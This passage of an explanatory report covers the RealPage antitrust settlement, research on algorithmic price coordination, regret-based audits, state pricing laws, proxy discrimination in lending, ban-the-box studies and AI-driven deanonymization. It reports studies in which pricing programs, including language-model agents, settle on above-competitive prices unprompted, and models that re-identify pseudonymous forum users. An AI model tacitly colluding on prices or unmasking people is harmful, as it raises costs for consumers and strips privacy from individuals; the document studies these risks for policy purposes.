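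The institute is right about this gap, which matters in practice because LRO depends on figures that landlords type in. The Justice Department acknowledges that these figures have in the past included nonpublic, competitively sensitive information. Yet it says the runtime rule ensures that recommendations rest "solely" on an owner's own nonpublic data or on public data, which is a stronger claim than the definition supports. Calder-Wang and Kim also found signs of coordination among LRO users, so the problem may persist even when a product does not collect rivals' data automatically.

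But the institute is wrong to say that RealPage may also use these data in training. Paragraph IV.A.3 of the judgment bars both Unaffiliated Property Data and Owner Inputted Data from training, and its exception for data at least 12 months old covers only Unaffiliated Property Data. RealPage therefore may not train on anything a landlord has typed in about a rival, however old.

The institute imagines a landlord in a concentrated market collecting all its competitors' lease forecasts and entering them into the software. RealPage could use the forecasts for that landlord but could not show them to the others. It is less clear whether RealPage could use them to calculate the other landlords' rents. The runtime ban does not cover them, and a recommended rent does not display the data behind it. However, the ban on disclosure applies to data in any form, so a court might decide that recommending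 such a rent discloses the data.

The institute acknowledges that a landlord that collects a rival's forecasts may also be breaking antitrust law, but it doubts that the government can police every local market. A separate proposed judgment would bar Willow Bridge, a landlord, from asking competitors for nonpublic data or using such data to set rents, whether the data arrives by phone, email, spreadsheet or any other route. The Justice Department describes a similar ban for Pinnacle. For these companies, the landlord's own duties would cover most of what RealPage's duties leave out. But the government sued only six landlords, and its settlements with landlords do not bind other companies that use the software.

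### What counts as a "Subject Property"

The institute also argues that the runtime ban is ambiguous. The judgment defines a "Subject Property" as one for which pricing software provides recommendations, and an "Unaffiliated Property" as one whose owner differs from the owner of a Subject Property. If "Subject Property" means only the building the software is currently pricing, every other owner's building is unaffiliated and the ban works as intended. But if it means every building that uses the software, only buildings outside RealPage's client base are unaffiliated, and RealPage could keep using all its clients' current data to price each client's apartments.

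The institute thinks other parts of the judgment favour the narrower meaning, and the case for it is strong. The judgment defines Unaffiliated Property Data as data belonging to owners of "multiple Subject Properties that together constitute Unaffiliated Properties". If no client's building could be unaffiliated, this definition would cover nothing. The exception for new buildings would also be unnecessary, since RealPage could already use other clients' data freely. The judgment also requires courts to interpret its terms in light of their purpose of restoring competition, even where the wording is unclear.

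A more plausible problem is that the definition mentions only owners of Subject Properties. Some landlords buy RealPage's market comparison reports but not its pricing software. Read literally, the definition might leave out the nonpublic data these landlords supply, although a court that considered the judgment's purpose would probably include that data.

Clearer drafting would still have been worthwhile. The institute notes that the government considered the terms of its 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster clear, but ten years later had to ask a court to clarify and strengthen them.

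### The government's reply and the court's approval

The government received eight public comments on the RealPage judgment. The Justice Department continued to support the judgment in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), published on 8 May.

News reports of the court's decision later that month conflict. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) has "preliminary approval" in its summary, despite its headline. Final approval is much more likely. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on 19 May that a federal judge had approved the settlement, and WSOC-TV reported that the judge had approved the final judgment. Preliminary approval is usual in class actions, but the Tunney Act does not require it, and by then the public had commented and the government had replied.

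However, a later document, the proposed judgment for Willow Bridge filed on 6 July, suggests that the RealPage judgment had not yet been entered, because it still describes what the company may do "after entry" of that judgment. This wording may date from an earlier draft, since the same document defines the RealPage judgment as one "entered" in the case.

The judgment lasts seven years, though the government may end it after four. A monitor will check compliance for at least roughly the first three years. If the government decides within five years that the terms have not fully repaired the harm, it can ask the court for further remedies.

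The judgment settles the government's civil claims over RealPage's past conduct, but no court ruled on whether the new software is lawful. RealPage denies wrongdoing, and its lawyer Stephen Weissman went too far when he said that the government had been willing to "bless the legality of RealPage's prior and planned product changes". The Justice Department points out that the judgment neither helps nor hinders private lawsuits.

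### The landlords and the states

By September 2026, five of the six landlords in the federal suit had agreed to settle with the government. Cortland settled in January 2025, on the day the government added the landlords to the case. Greystar followed in August 2025 and LivCor in December, according to the Justice Department's case page, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*. Willow Bridge settled in July 2026 and Pinnacle in September. Greystar manages more than 820,000 apartments, according to Courthouse News. *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (Fowler, 2026) reports that Greystar's judgment received final approval on 2 March 2026.

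The Justice Department's proposed judgment for Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, bars the company from using outside products trained on other owners' nonpublic data, however old, unless those products comply with the RealPage judgment, which has a looser training rule. Because this exception also overrides the rules for Willow Bridge's own software, it may allow that software to follow RealPage's training rule. Other software suppliers can certify that they meet either standard. The institute predicted that the RealPage settlement would become a model for later agreements, and its terms are already the minimum standard for Willow Bridge.

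The federal judgments do not settle other plaintiffs' claims, as the Justice Department (2025) stressed in its reply to a comment on the Cortland settlement. Greystar agreed to pay nine states $7 million. LivCor agreed to pay nine states the same amount, and a judge approved the deal in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). Renters sued separately, and a federal court has approved settlements totaling nearly $360 million in their cases, according to Strupp's November report, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026).

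Kentucky and the District of Columbia filed separate cases. Greystar has settled with Kentucky (Law360, *Greystar Settles Out Of Kentucky's RealPage Antitrust Case*). The District has reached settlements worth $9.3 million with two landlords (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). Its suit against RealPage and other landlords was due for trial on 29 March 2027, but the judge cancelled that date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

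RealPage has argued in the federal case that its settlement with the government leaves the states with nothing to sue over. The states have asked the court to reject this argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. If the court agrees, the states could still seek tighter limits on RealPage's data than the federal government accepted.

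## Can pricing systems coordinate using only permitted data?

Pricing systems can keep prices high without any confidential data, at least in theory and in simulations. Competitors may all follow one pricing rule, or separate programs may learn to avoid undercutting each other by watching public prices. A ban on nonpublic data, like the one the RealPage judgment imposes at runtime, prevents neither. There is much less evidence about how often this happens in real markets. The proposed remedies have drawbacks, since some would stop programs from using rivals' public prices and others would require regulators to test the resulting prices.

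### One pricing rule for every landlord

The American Antitrust Institute's comments on the RealPage settlement give an example in which the software advises every landlord in a market to raise rents by an arbitrary 20 percent. Each landlord knows its competitors have probably received similar advice, so it can safely raise its own rents by 10 percent. A $2,000 apartment then costs $2,200 throughout the market, and nobody has used any nonpublic data. Fisher (2025), the institute's senior counsel, uses the term "algorithmic cartel manager" for a shared program that collects competitors' information and sets their pricing rules. The institute argues that either function can restrain competition on its own.

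The word "safely" is the weak point in the example, because landlords who receive the same recommendation are still tempted to undercut the building across the street. Something else has to remove that temptation, such as an understanding among the landlords or the expectation that rivals will see a lower asking rent online and match it.

A vendor might still seem to have a reason to recommend high prices, because its program competes against itself whenever two rivals license it. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, asked whether a vendor would do this if it had no agreement with its clients and earned only a licence fee. In their model, a firm that charges p sells a − bp + dP, where P is its rivals' average price and a is the strength of demand in one part of the market. The vendor can observe a, but the firms cannot. If μ is the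 average of a and c is the cost of each unit, firms without the software charge

(μ + bc) / (2b − d).

With μ at 100, b at 2, d at 1 and c at $10, this price is $40. The vendor could persuade its clients to charge more than $40 on average, but it earns higher fees by keeping the average at $40 and varying prices more with demand. Its clients charge more than competing firms would where demand is strong, and less where it is weak. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) reached a similar result earlier and explained that a higher average price would make it more attractive for a firm to refuse the software and undercut the rivals that use it.

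Customers can lose even if the average price across months stays the same. Suppose 100 people rent apartments in a busy month at $2,100 and 50 rent in a quiet month at $1,900. The average tenant pays $2,033. If the software changes the rents to $2,200 and $1,800, and the same people rent, the average tenant pays $2,067, because more people rent in the busy month.

These results count against the institute's example, but they depend on the model's assumptions. Harrington and Ortner assume a single vendor and firms too small to affect the market individually, assumptions that do not fit a city where a few landlords own most of the large buildings. Harrington discloses that a defendant in private litigation over such a vendor had retained him, though no one connected with the litigation funded the study. In another article from 2025, Harrington argued that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend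 high prices without its clients' knowledge.

If the firms do have an agreement, however, better software supports higher prices, as Harrington (2026) explains in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*. A firm that leaves the agreement can undercut the others, but it loses the software's ability to follow demand. The more valuable that ability is, the higher the markup a firm will accept to keep it.

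This difference suggests a way to test whether clients have an agreement. If they do, their prices should rise as more competitors adopt the software, whereas without one their average price should not change. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* adds that, under an agreement, adopters should on average charge more than firms without the software. Calder-Wang and Kim found that rents were higher where more neighbouring buildings used the same software, which is consistent with an agreement, though higher local costs could also explain it.

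Laboratory evidence gives less reason for concern. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants played a series of repeated pricing games. Those who could hand their pricing to an algorithm charged more in the first game than participants without one, but less in the last. Participants who only received the algorithm's recommendations also ended up with lower prices than those without it.

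A shared algorithm can align firms' prices even if it adds no markup. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two firms that use algorithms to predict what different customers will pay. If both use the same algorithm and it overestimates what a customer will pay, both quote too high a price and neither undercuts the other. Each firm may have chosen the algorithm because it was the best available, and that choice is unlikely to break competition law.

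### When a shared rule counts as an agreement

American courts have not settled what a plaintiff must show beyond competitors' use of a common vendor. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, customers accused several Las Vegas hotels of fixing room prices by licensing the same software. A federal judge in Nevada dismissed the claim that the hotels had conspired with each other, and later the claim that their separate licences with the vendor unreasonably restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on 15 August 2025, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025).

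According to Baker McKenzie's *United States Ninth Circuit on Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the court reasoned that competitors do not violate section 1 by each deciding to adopt similar pricing tools. The hotels were also free to reject the recommended prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reported.

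On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a suit against Atlantic City casino hotels over Cendyn's Rainmaker software, which was also at issue in the Las Vegas case. The court held that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged a price-fixing agreement among the hotels, according to Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels*. The two rulings do not directly conflict, because the Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped their claim of a conspiracy among the hotels before the Ninth Circuit ruled.

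Proving such an agreement is difficult even with access to the vendor's emails. If a manufacturer discusses retail prices with competing shops, the conversation looks suspicious. But Harrington points out that a pricing vendor's clients pay it to discuss prices. A message would be incriminating only if it went further, for example if the vendor told each client that the program will produce prices above the competitive level and that the client's rivals are hearing the same thing.

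In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) argues that an unlawful agreement does not require nonpublic information, shared intent or a collective decision. Sethi would treat coordination between algorithms as a tacit agreement if some inefficient mechanism makes it possible and a court has a practical way to remove that mechanism. On this view, a vendor could not defend itself just by showing that all its data were public.

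### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Firms may not need a common vendor to coordinate prices. In 2020, the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published an influential simulation of two sellers that each used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each seller's program kept a table that scored every price it could charge next, for each pair of prices the sellers might have charged in the previous round. The program usually chose the price with the highest score but sometimes tried one at random. It then adjusted the chosen price's score according to the profit it earned and the profit it expected to earn later.

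In the main setup, each unit costs $1, the competitive price is about $1.47, and the price that maximizes the sellers' combined profit is about $1.92. The programs typically earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit available from collusion. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Nobody had programmed this punishment. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that an investigator who read the source code would find no intent to collude.

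The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behaviour, so it seemed unlikely to appear in a market where prices change once a day. Language models weakened that objection. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each model a description of its task and a record of past prices, sales and profits, and asked it for the next price. The models reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, although the instructions did not mention collusion. Small changes in wording affected prices, which were lower when the instructions reminded the models that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

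Programs can also arrive at high prices without punishing each other. Suppose a building loses ten tenants if it alone raises the rent by $100, but only four if its rival raises the rent by $100 too. Each building's software uses only that building's rents and vacancies. If the two programs happen to raise rents together, each records four departures, underestimates how strongly tenants respond to rent, and recommends another increase. This could happen even under a ban on all rivals' data, public or private. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies mistakes of this kind and checks its results on Calder-Wang and Kim's model of rental demand.

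*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms that see only public prices and their own profits have a positive probability of settling permanently on prices above the competitive level. An investigator who looks for retaliation after price cuts could miss this pricing.

Several findings suggest the problem is narrower than these simulations imply. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) found that prices fell towards the competitive level as more sellers joined the market. In a market with ten sellers, high prices appeared only if most used the same type of algorithm. Other researchers have found that more advanced algorithms can earn more than Q-learning without colluding.

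Evidence from real markets is limited. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites a study of German petrol stations in which prices rose substantially after both stations in a two-station market switched to algorithmic pricing. But a third party supplied the software, so the increase could have come from a shared rule, separate programs learning to avoid price cuts, or both.

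### How much a program sees of its rival

Most simulations let all the programs change their prices at the same moment, which rarely happens in a shop or on a website. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) instead simulated two Q-learning programs that updated their prices at random times, and varied the chance that both would update together. The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0 (competitive profits) to 1 (the highest joint profit). They also forced price cuts and looked for punishment followed by a return to high prices.

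The result depended strongly on what each program could see.

| What the program sees | When both update together | When they update separately |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its rival | Prices above the competitive level, unless the programs experiment often | Roughly competitive prices |
| The rival's average price since the program's own last update | High profits and clear punishment of price cuts | Profits barely above those from random play, and little punishment |
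| The rival's current price | High profits and clear punishment | High profits and clear punishment |

Two pricing programs that receive no data about each other can still coordinate on a high price, but this depends on timing. While both charge a low price, each program's score for that price gradually falls until it is below the score for a high price. If they switch together, both earn more and keep the high price for a while. If only one can switch, it loses customers to its cheaper rival and returns to the low price.

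Showing a pricing program a rival's average price over time, instead of its current price, probably weakens coordination because it makes a price cut harder to recognize. An average of $1.80 might mean a steady $1.80, or $1.90 followed by a recent cut to $1.50. Conjeaud and his co-authors therefore suggest that online marketplaces give sellers' programs only these averages. Regulators could also limit automated collection of prices from websites, which would reduce the data available to programs while still letting customers see current prices.

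This approach applies the older idea of aggregation to information that is already public. It is promising, but the evidence comes from simulations of two sellers using one simple type of algorithm, Q-learning. In the versions where programs could see a rival's price, each setting was run only ten times. A language model might infer more from an average than Q-learning does. The averages in the study also covered a single rival, so they would fail the safety zone's old requirement of five contributors.

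### Limits on reacting to rivals' prices

The economists Brown and MacKay argue for a stricter input rule, which would limit pricing algorithms that react to rivals' prices. Their argument holds even if the programs neither learn nor punish. In the earlier example of two petrol stations, where c is cost and t measures drivers' preference for the nearer station, both charge c + t when neither reacts to the other's price.

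Now suppose each station uses a program that raises its price by r cents whenever the other raises its price by one cent. A station that charges more loses fewer customers, because its rival automatically follows. Each station does best against the other's program when both charge

c + t / (1 − r).

If c is 100 cents, t is 8 and drivers keep buying, the price is 108 cents when r is zero, 116 when r is 0.5, and 132 when r is 0.75. When r is 1, each station matches the other's price exactly, and only drivers' willingness to buy petrol limits the price. Neither station has agreed to anything or given up a profitable opportunity, so a prosecutor would find no collusion in the usual sense. A ban on reacting sets r to zero and brings the price back to 108 cents.

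MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, stress that a single firm with a superior algorithm can start this process. Because the harm does not depend on collusion, they conclude that antitrust law cannot solve it and propose regulating when and how firms set prices. Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, also favours rules based on how a pricing system works, including the range of data it takes in, over applying collusion law designed for people to algorithms.

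Some of these rules would be easy to find. Chen's example is an instruction to match a named competitor's lowest price unless it falls below the seller's own minimum. An inspector could read that in the program's code. It would be harder to deal with an employee who checks a rival's website every morning and adjusts the program by hand.

A ban on reacting to rivals would also prevent useful competition, because a shop could not match a rival's sale. In a 1988 case that Hartline and colleagues quote, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without considering its competitors' likely reactions. A rule limited to automated inputs is easier to write than such an order, but it still has to distinguish programs that match price cuts from programs that discourage them, and the same program may do both.

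Limiting how often firms may change prices is another option, but it could backfire if it makes every seller change prices at the same time. Western Australia has required petrol stations to update their prices simultaneously, once a day, since 2001. Conjeaud and colleagues report that most academic research links the scheme to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany published petrol prices without making stations change them together, and competition improved.

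### Testing the prices instead

An auditor can test a pricing program by its outputs, without knowing what data it used. Hartline and colleagues propose auditing a seller's records to see whether it could have earned more by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. A competing seller should miss few such opportunities, unlike a colluding seller, which repeatedly passes up profitable price cuts.

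Suppose two sellers offer similar products. Each buyer values each product at between $0 and $100, with every combination equally likely, and buys the one that gives more value for its price. The first seller's cost is $10 and the second's is $20. If they competed, they would charge about $50 and $55. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) simulated this market with Q-learning programs, which usually settled on the equivalent of $60 and $65. The table shows the first seller's options while its rival charges $65.

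| First seller's price | Chance that a buyer chooses it | Expected profit if its cost is $10 | Expected profit if its cost is $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 43.9 percent | $17.55 | $8.78 |
| $55 | 38.9 percent | $17.49 | $9.72 |
| $60 | 33.9 percent | $16.94 | $10.16 |
| $65 | 28.9 percent | $15.88 | $10.11 |

At its true cost of $10, the seller earns $16.94 from each potential buyer but could have earned $17.55 by charging $50. The missing 61 cents is its "regret". To calculate this over many rounds, the auditor looks for the best replacement for each price the seller used:

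R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [u(σ(p)) − u(p)].

Here T is the number of rounds, p is the price in each round, and u is the profit a price would have earned in that round. The rule σ replaces one price with another, for example "whenever the seller charged $60, charge $50". If R approaches zero for every seller, the market approaches a competitive outcome.

The auditor has to test all the sellers. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that a seller whose own regret is low can still charge high prices because of a rival's strategy, though that rival would fail the audit. The auditor must also allow a different replacement for each price the seller charged. If it compared the seller's record only with charging one fixed price throughout, two sellers could both pass while charging more than the competitive level.

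The original audit requires programs to try every price occasionally so that it can estimate what would have happened at other prices. The 2025 version drops this requirement. For prices the seller did not try, it assumes the worst case consistent with the recorded sales, so a seller with too little evidence fails the audit.

The audit's largest weakness is that the auditor may not know the seller's cost. If the auditor believes that the cost could be $30, then $60 is the best price in the table and the estimated regret falls to zero. In the simulation, the seller's estimated regret was about four times as high at its true cost as at a supposed cost of $30. A regulator could require programs to record the costs that sellers enter, but this would not be enough for apartments. A landlord's cost of letting an apartment today includes giving up the chance of finding a better-paying tenant next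 month, which does not appear on any bill.

A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. A seller that prices badly can fail without colluding, though Hartline and his co-authors think this is unlikely to matter because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain.

The audit needs a lot of data. The simulation ran for a million rounds, and in the original method, detecting half as much regret takes about four times as many rounds. An online shop with constant sales might produce enough records, but an apartment building that signs a few hundred leases a year would not. The audit is therefore least practical for rental housing, the market that prompted most of the new laws.

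### What lawmakers chose

Cities mostly chose narrow restrictions on the data that rent-setting software may use. San Francisco's 2024 ordinance bans the sale and use of rent-setting software that processes competitors' nonpublic data. It does not cover software that uses only public data or the landlord's own records, so it is narrower than the outright ban on algorithmic rent-setting that Hartline and colleagues describe.

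California and New York went further in October 2025. California's AB 325 applies to every industry and covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, public or not. It prohibits both using such a method in an agreement to restrain trade and coercing anyone to adopt the recommended price. It also lets a plaintiff start a case without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action, which would help plaintiffs in disputes like the one over the Las Vegas hotels.

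New York's law bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and processes rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords. It applies only to rental housing, but it does not require coercion or proof that landlords agreed on rents. The law does not exempt public data, and it covers historical data and training, so it is stricter than the RealPage judgment, which allows some training on older records.

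Neither law clearly covers the institute's example. If landlords freely follow a recommended 20 percent increase, nobody has coerced them, and California would still need to prove an agreement. New York's law applies only to software that collects landlords' data, so a program that gave every landlord the same arbitrary advice could fall outside it. Both laws also focus on software that combines competitors' data or serves several firms, so they leave out many programs that firms build separately and that learn from their own results.

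The broader definitions also create a constitutional problem. RealPage sued Berkeley, California, in April 2025 over the city's ban on rent-setting algorithms, and New York in November 2025 over the state's law. It argued in both cases that its recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) gives this argument some support. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors, and treated the restriction as a limit on speech.

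The states' best argument is that they are regulating how landlords set rents, and that competitors cannot escape antitrust law by putting a price-fixing scheme into words. This argument is strongest when the software pools confidential records or helps landlords carry out an agreement. It is weaker when a landlord pays for advice based on advertised rents, because anyone may read those rents and a human consultant could give the same advice.

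## Can a system infer the information it was denied?

A system can often infer the information it was denied, because the permitted data usually contain traces of it. A lender that deletes race from its records may still hold a postcode, an income and a shopping history, which together predict race well. Rules that strip names from text or remove facts from training data have the same weakness, and language models can now make such inferences at little expense. An input restriction can still make the inference harder, and may be worth having even when it changes few decisions.

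### How a proxy replaces a forbidden fact

A proxy is a permitted variable that carries much of the information in a forbidden one. Suppose a lender serves two equal-sized groups, A and B, whose members have similar savings. In past data, members of B defaulted more often than members of A with the same savings, so the lender's model sets a higher savings requirement for B. In each group, 80 percent of applicants meet the lower requirement and 50 percent meet the higher one. The lender therefore approves 80 percent of A and 50 percent of B.

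A new law then requires the lender to delete group membership. The model still has each applicant's postcode and two facts from their purchase history, such as their usual supermarket and phone company. Each clue points to the right group 85 percent of the time, and errors are independent within each group. If the model follows the majority of the three clues, it places 93.9 percent of applicants in the right group. All three clues are right for 61.4 percent of applicants (0.85³), and exactly two are right for 32.5 percent (3 × 0.85² × 0.15). The gap in approval rates is 30 × (2a − 1) percentage points, where a is the share of applicants the model places correctly.

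| What the model has besides savings | Applicants placed in the right group | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership | 100 percent | 80 percent | 50 percent | 30 points |
| Postcode and two purchase clues | 93.9 percent | 78.2 percent | 51.8 percent | 26.4 points |
| Two purchase clues | 85 percent | 75.5 percent | 54.5 percent | 21 points |

The model only has to learn that people with certain postcodes and purchases default more often; it doesn't have to work out anyone's group as a separate step. Banning postcodes as well narrows the gap to 21 points, but most of it remains because the model still has the purchase clues. Three real clues would reveal less than these three do, because real clues overlap more (neighbours tend to use the same supermarket, for example), but a real lender may have hundreds of them.

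### Gillis's case against input rules in lending

US fair lending law forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age or marital status, among other things, and lenders have traditionally complied by leaving these facts out of their decisions. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) argues that this no longer works when an algorithm sets the price of credit, because the algorithm can discriminate even if nobody gives it the forbidden facts.

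She tested the belief with a hypothetical lender, whose algorithm learned to predict default from Federal Reserve Bank of Boston data on 2,000 mortgage applicants, with more than 40 variables for each. She then applied the algorithm to 2,000 other applicants. To see how much the permitted variables revealed, she removed age and tried to predict from the rest whether an applicant was older or younger than the local median. Given one older and one younger applicant, the algorithm would rank them correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For marital status, the figure was 90 percent. The data consisted mostly of traditional lending variables, so a lender with shopping or phone records could probably do better.

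When Gillis dropped race and its obvious proxies, the ten variables most closely correlated with it, the difference in median predicted risk between white and minority applicants shrank but did not disappear. Part of the reduction came from having fewer variables, which pushed everyone's predictions closer together. Variables that individually reveal little about race may reveal much more in combination.

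Intuition is also a poor guide to which variables are proxies. Postcodes are the standard example of a proxy for race, but Gillis found that the ordinary lending variables predicted whether a borrower was Black more accurately than postcode areas did. (Her text attaches the higher of the two scores, 0.86 and 0.79, to postcodes, which contradicts her description of the results and is probably a slip.)

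Hiding a protected trait can even widen the gap in predictions between groups. Gillis gives the example of a lender that uses college attendance as a sign of ability, in a society where colleges discriminate against minority applicants. Suppose half of each group has high ability and a default risk of 2 percent, and the rest have a risk of 10 percent. All the high-ability white applicants went to college but only half the high-ability minority applicants did, and nobody else attended. Average risk is 6 percent in both groups. A model with access to race can predict that a minority applicant without a degree is less likely to default than a white applicant without one. If 90 percent of the training data are about white applicants, a model without access to race predicts a risk of 9.6 percent for everyone without a degree. Its average prediction rises to 7.7 percent for minority applicants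 and falls to 5.8 percent for white applicants.

Some scholars propose a short list of approved inputs instead. Gillis objects that such a list would favour people whom the old system already served. Credit scores usually count mortgage payments but not rent payments, so a reliable tenant may look like someone with no record. She cites a finding by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, that one algorithmic lender's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model, and that its average interest rates were 16 percent lower. She would rather regulators test a model's results, for example by comparing the prices it sets for similar borrowers from different groups.

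Gillis's simulation shows convincingly that information about protected traits remains in the data, but it is weaker evidence about how much lenders' models use that information. She predicted age in a separate exercise, and age may add little to a prediction of default that already uses a borrower's income and debts. She also simulated the default rates, estimating them from which applications lenders had turned down and scaling them to match public default statistics. Part of the racial gap may therefore reflect past lending decisions rather than actual repayment.

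### Rules before training, before use and after use

In later work, Gillis is less dismissive of input rules. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish rules that apply before training, to the finished model before anyone uses it, and after a firm has put it to use. An input restriction applies before training, so the regulator has to write it without knowing what the training data will show.

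They illustrate the drawback with a lender that can choose a risky or a conservative lending policy. One time in four, the training data show that a downturn is certain. The regulator then wants the conservative policy, but the lender always prefers the risky one. Hiding this information from the lender leaves the regulator's average payoff at 2, because the lender would have taken the risk anyway. A heavy penalty for bad results also yields 2, because it makes the lender cautious even when the outlook is good. If the regulator inspects the model before use and requires the conservative policy only when the data show a downturn, the payoff rises to 2.75, minus the cost of the inspection. Inspecting only after a bad result gives the same benefit at a quarter of the average cost, provided the threat of punishment is strong enough to make the lender comply in advance.

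Nobody can inspect and test a loan officer's judgment before the officer starts lending, as they can with a model. But the argument assumes that a regulator can understand the model it inspects. Gillis and her co-authors accept that an input rule can be the better choice if inspecting models is very expensive, or if the regulator and the firm disagree about the use of a particular fact. They also recognize that privacy or ethics may justify excluding a fact regardless of the effect on lending.

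### What employers did when they could not ask

People also guess when a rule hides a fact they care about. In the United States, "ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications, though employers can usually check later. Supporters hoped the laws would particularly help Black men, who are more likely to have a record.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. They randomly assigned each applicant a distinctively Black or white name and either a felony conviction or no conviction. Employers that asked about records were 63 percent more likely to call back an applicant without a record. Before the laws, white applicants to these employers received 7 percent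 more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After the employers removed the question, white applicants received 43 percent more.

Agan and Starr conclude that employers used race to guess who had a record, and overestimated the racial difference in conviction rates. Random assignment makes the measured racial gaps reliable, and employers that had never asked about records served as a comparison for changes over time. However, a callback is only an early step towards a job, and the experiment covered one type of applicant in two neighbouring places.

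Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, measured actual employment. They used 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, and estimated the laws' effect from differences in when places adopted them. For young Black men without a college degree, the laws reduced the probability of having a job by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5 percent.

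Burton and Wasser dispute this result in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*. They corrected errors in the list of laws and repeated the analysis. The household survey still gave similar estimates, but the much larger American Community Survey showed no statistically significant effect. Many of the early laws also applied only to public employers, so a large fall in total employment is harder to explain. The callback experiment is therefore the stronger evidence that employers guess, and the effect on employment remains uncertain.

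The laws' effect on people with records is also unclear. *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment* (Craigie, 2020) found that the laws made people with convictions more likely to get public-sector jobs. But *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* (Rose, 2021) found that a Seattle law had almost no effect on their employment or earnings, perhaps because employers checked records later instead.

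### Why a leaky ban may still be worthwhile

A supporter of these bans can reply that they were never only about hiring rates, and that they also protect dignity by keeping certain facts out of certain decisions. An applicant who doesn't have to declare an old conviction on the first form can meet the employer before the subject comes up, and then explain it. A borrower may object to a bank pricing a loan by religion even if the price would be the same without it. Nissenbaum's theory similarly judges a flow of information by its setting. Proxies weaken this defence without defeating it. If an employer replaces the question about convictions with a guess based on race, the ban has replaced one indignity with another, which may fall on people who have no record at all.

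Another defence of a ban is that it forces decision-makers to find better evidence. An employer who cannot ask about convictions could check references or set a short work test, and a lender that cannot use age could look at whether the applicant pays the rent on time. This works only if the better evidence is available and takes little more time or money than guessing. In the hiring experiment, the name was already on the form, while a reference would have required a phone call. The defence also conflicts with a short list of permitted inputs, because a lender cannot replace age with rent payments if the list leaves them out.

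A regulator that wants to change outcomes therefore has to consider what decision-makers will use in place of the hidden information. For the hiring laws, that might mean hiding names as well as convictions at the first stage. But removing names is less useful when software can infer them from everything else an applicant has written.

### Finding a person in anonymized text

Anonymization has never made re-identification impossible. Years ago, researchers showed they could match film ratings that Netflix had published without names to public IMDb profiles. But this took specialist methods and tidy data. Most people who wrote online under a pseudonym were safe because nobody would spend hours looking for them.

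Language models removed much of the work of inferring personal facts from text. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for facts such as each user's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. In one example, a writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" at a junction, and the model infers Melbourne, which is known for that unusual traffic rule.

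By 2026, models could also identify the person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each user to a model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 of them, or 67 percent, and about 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

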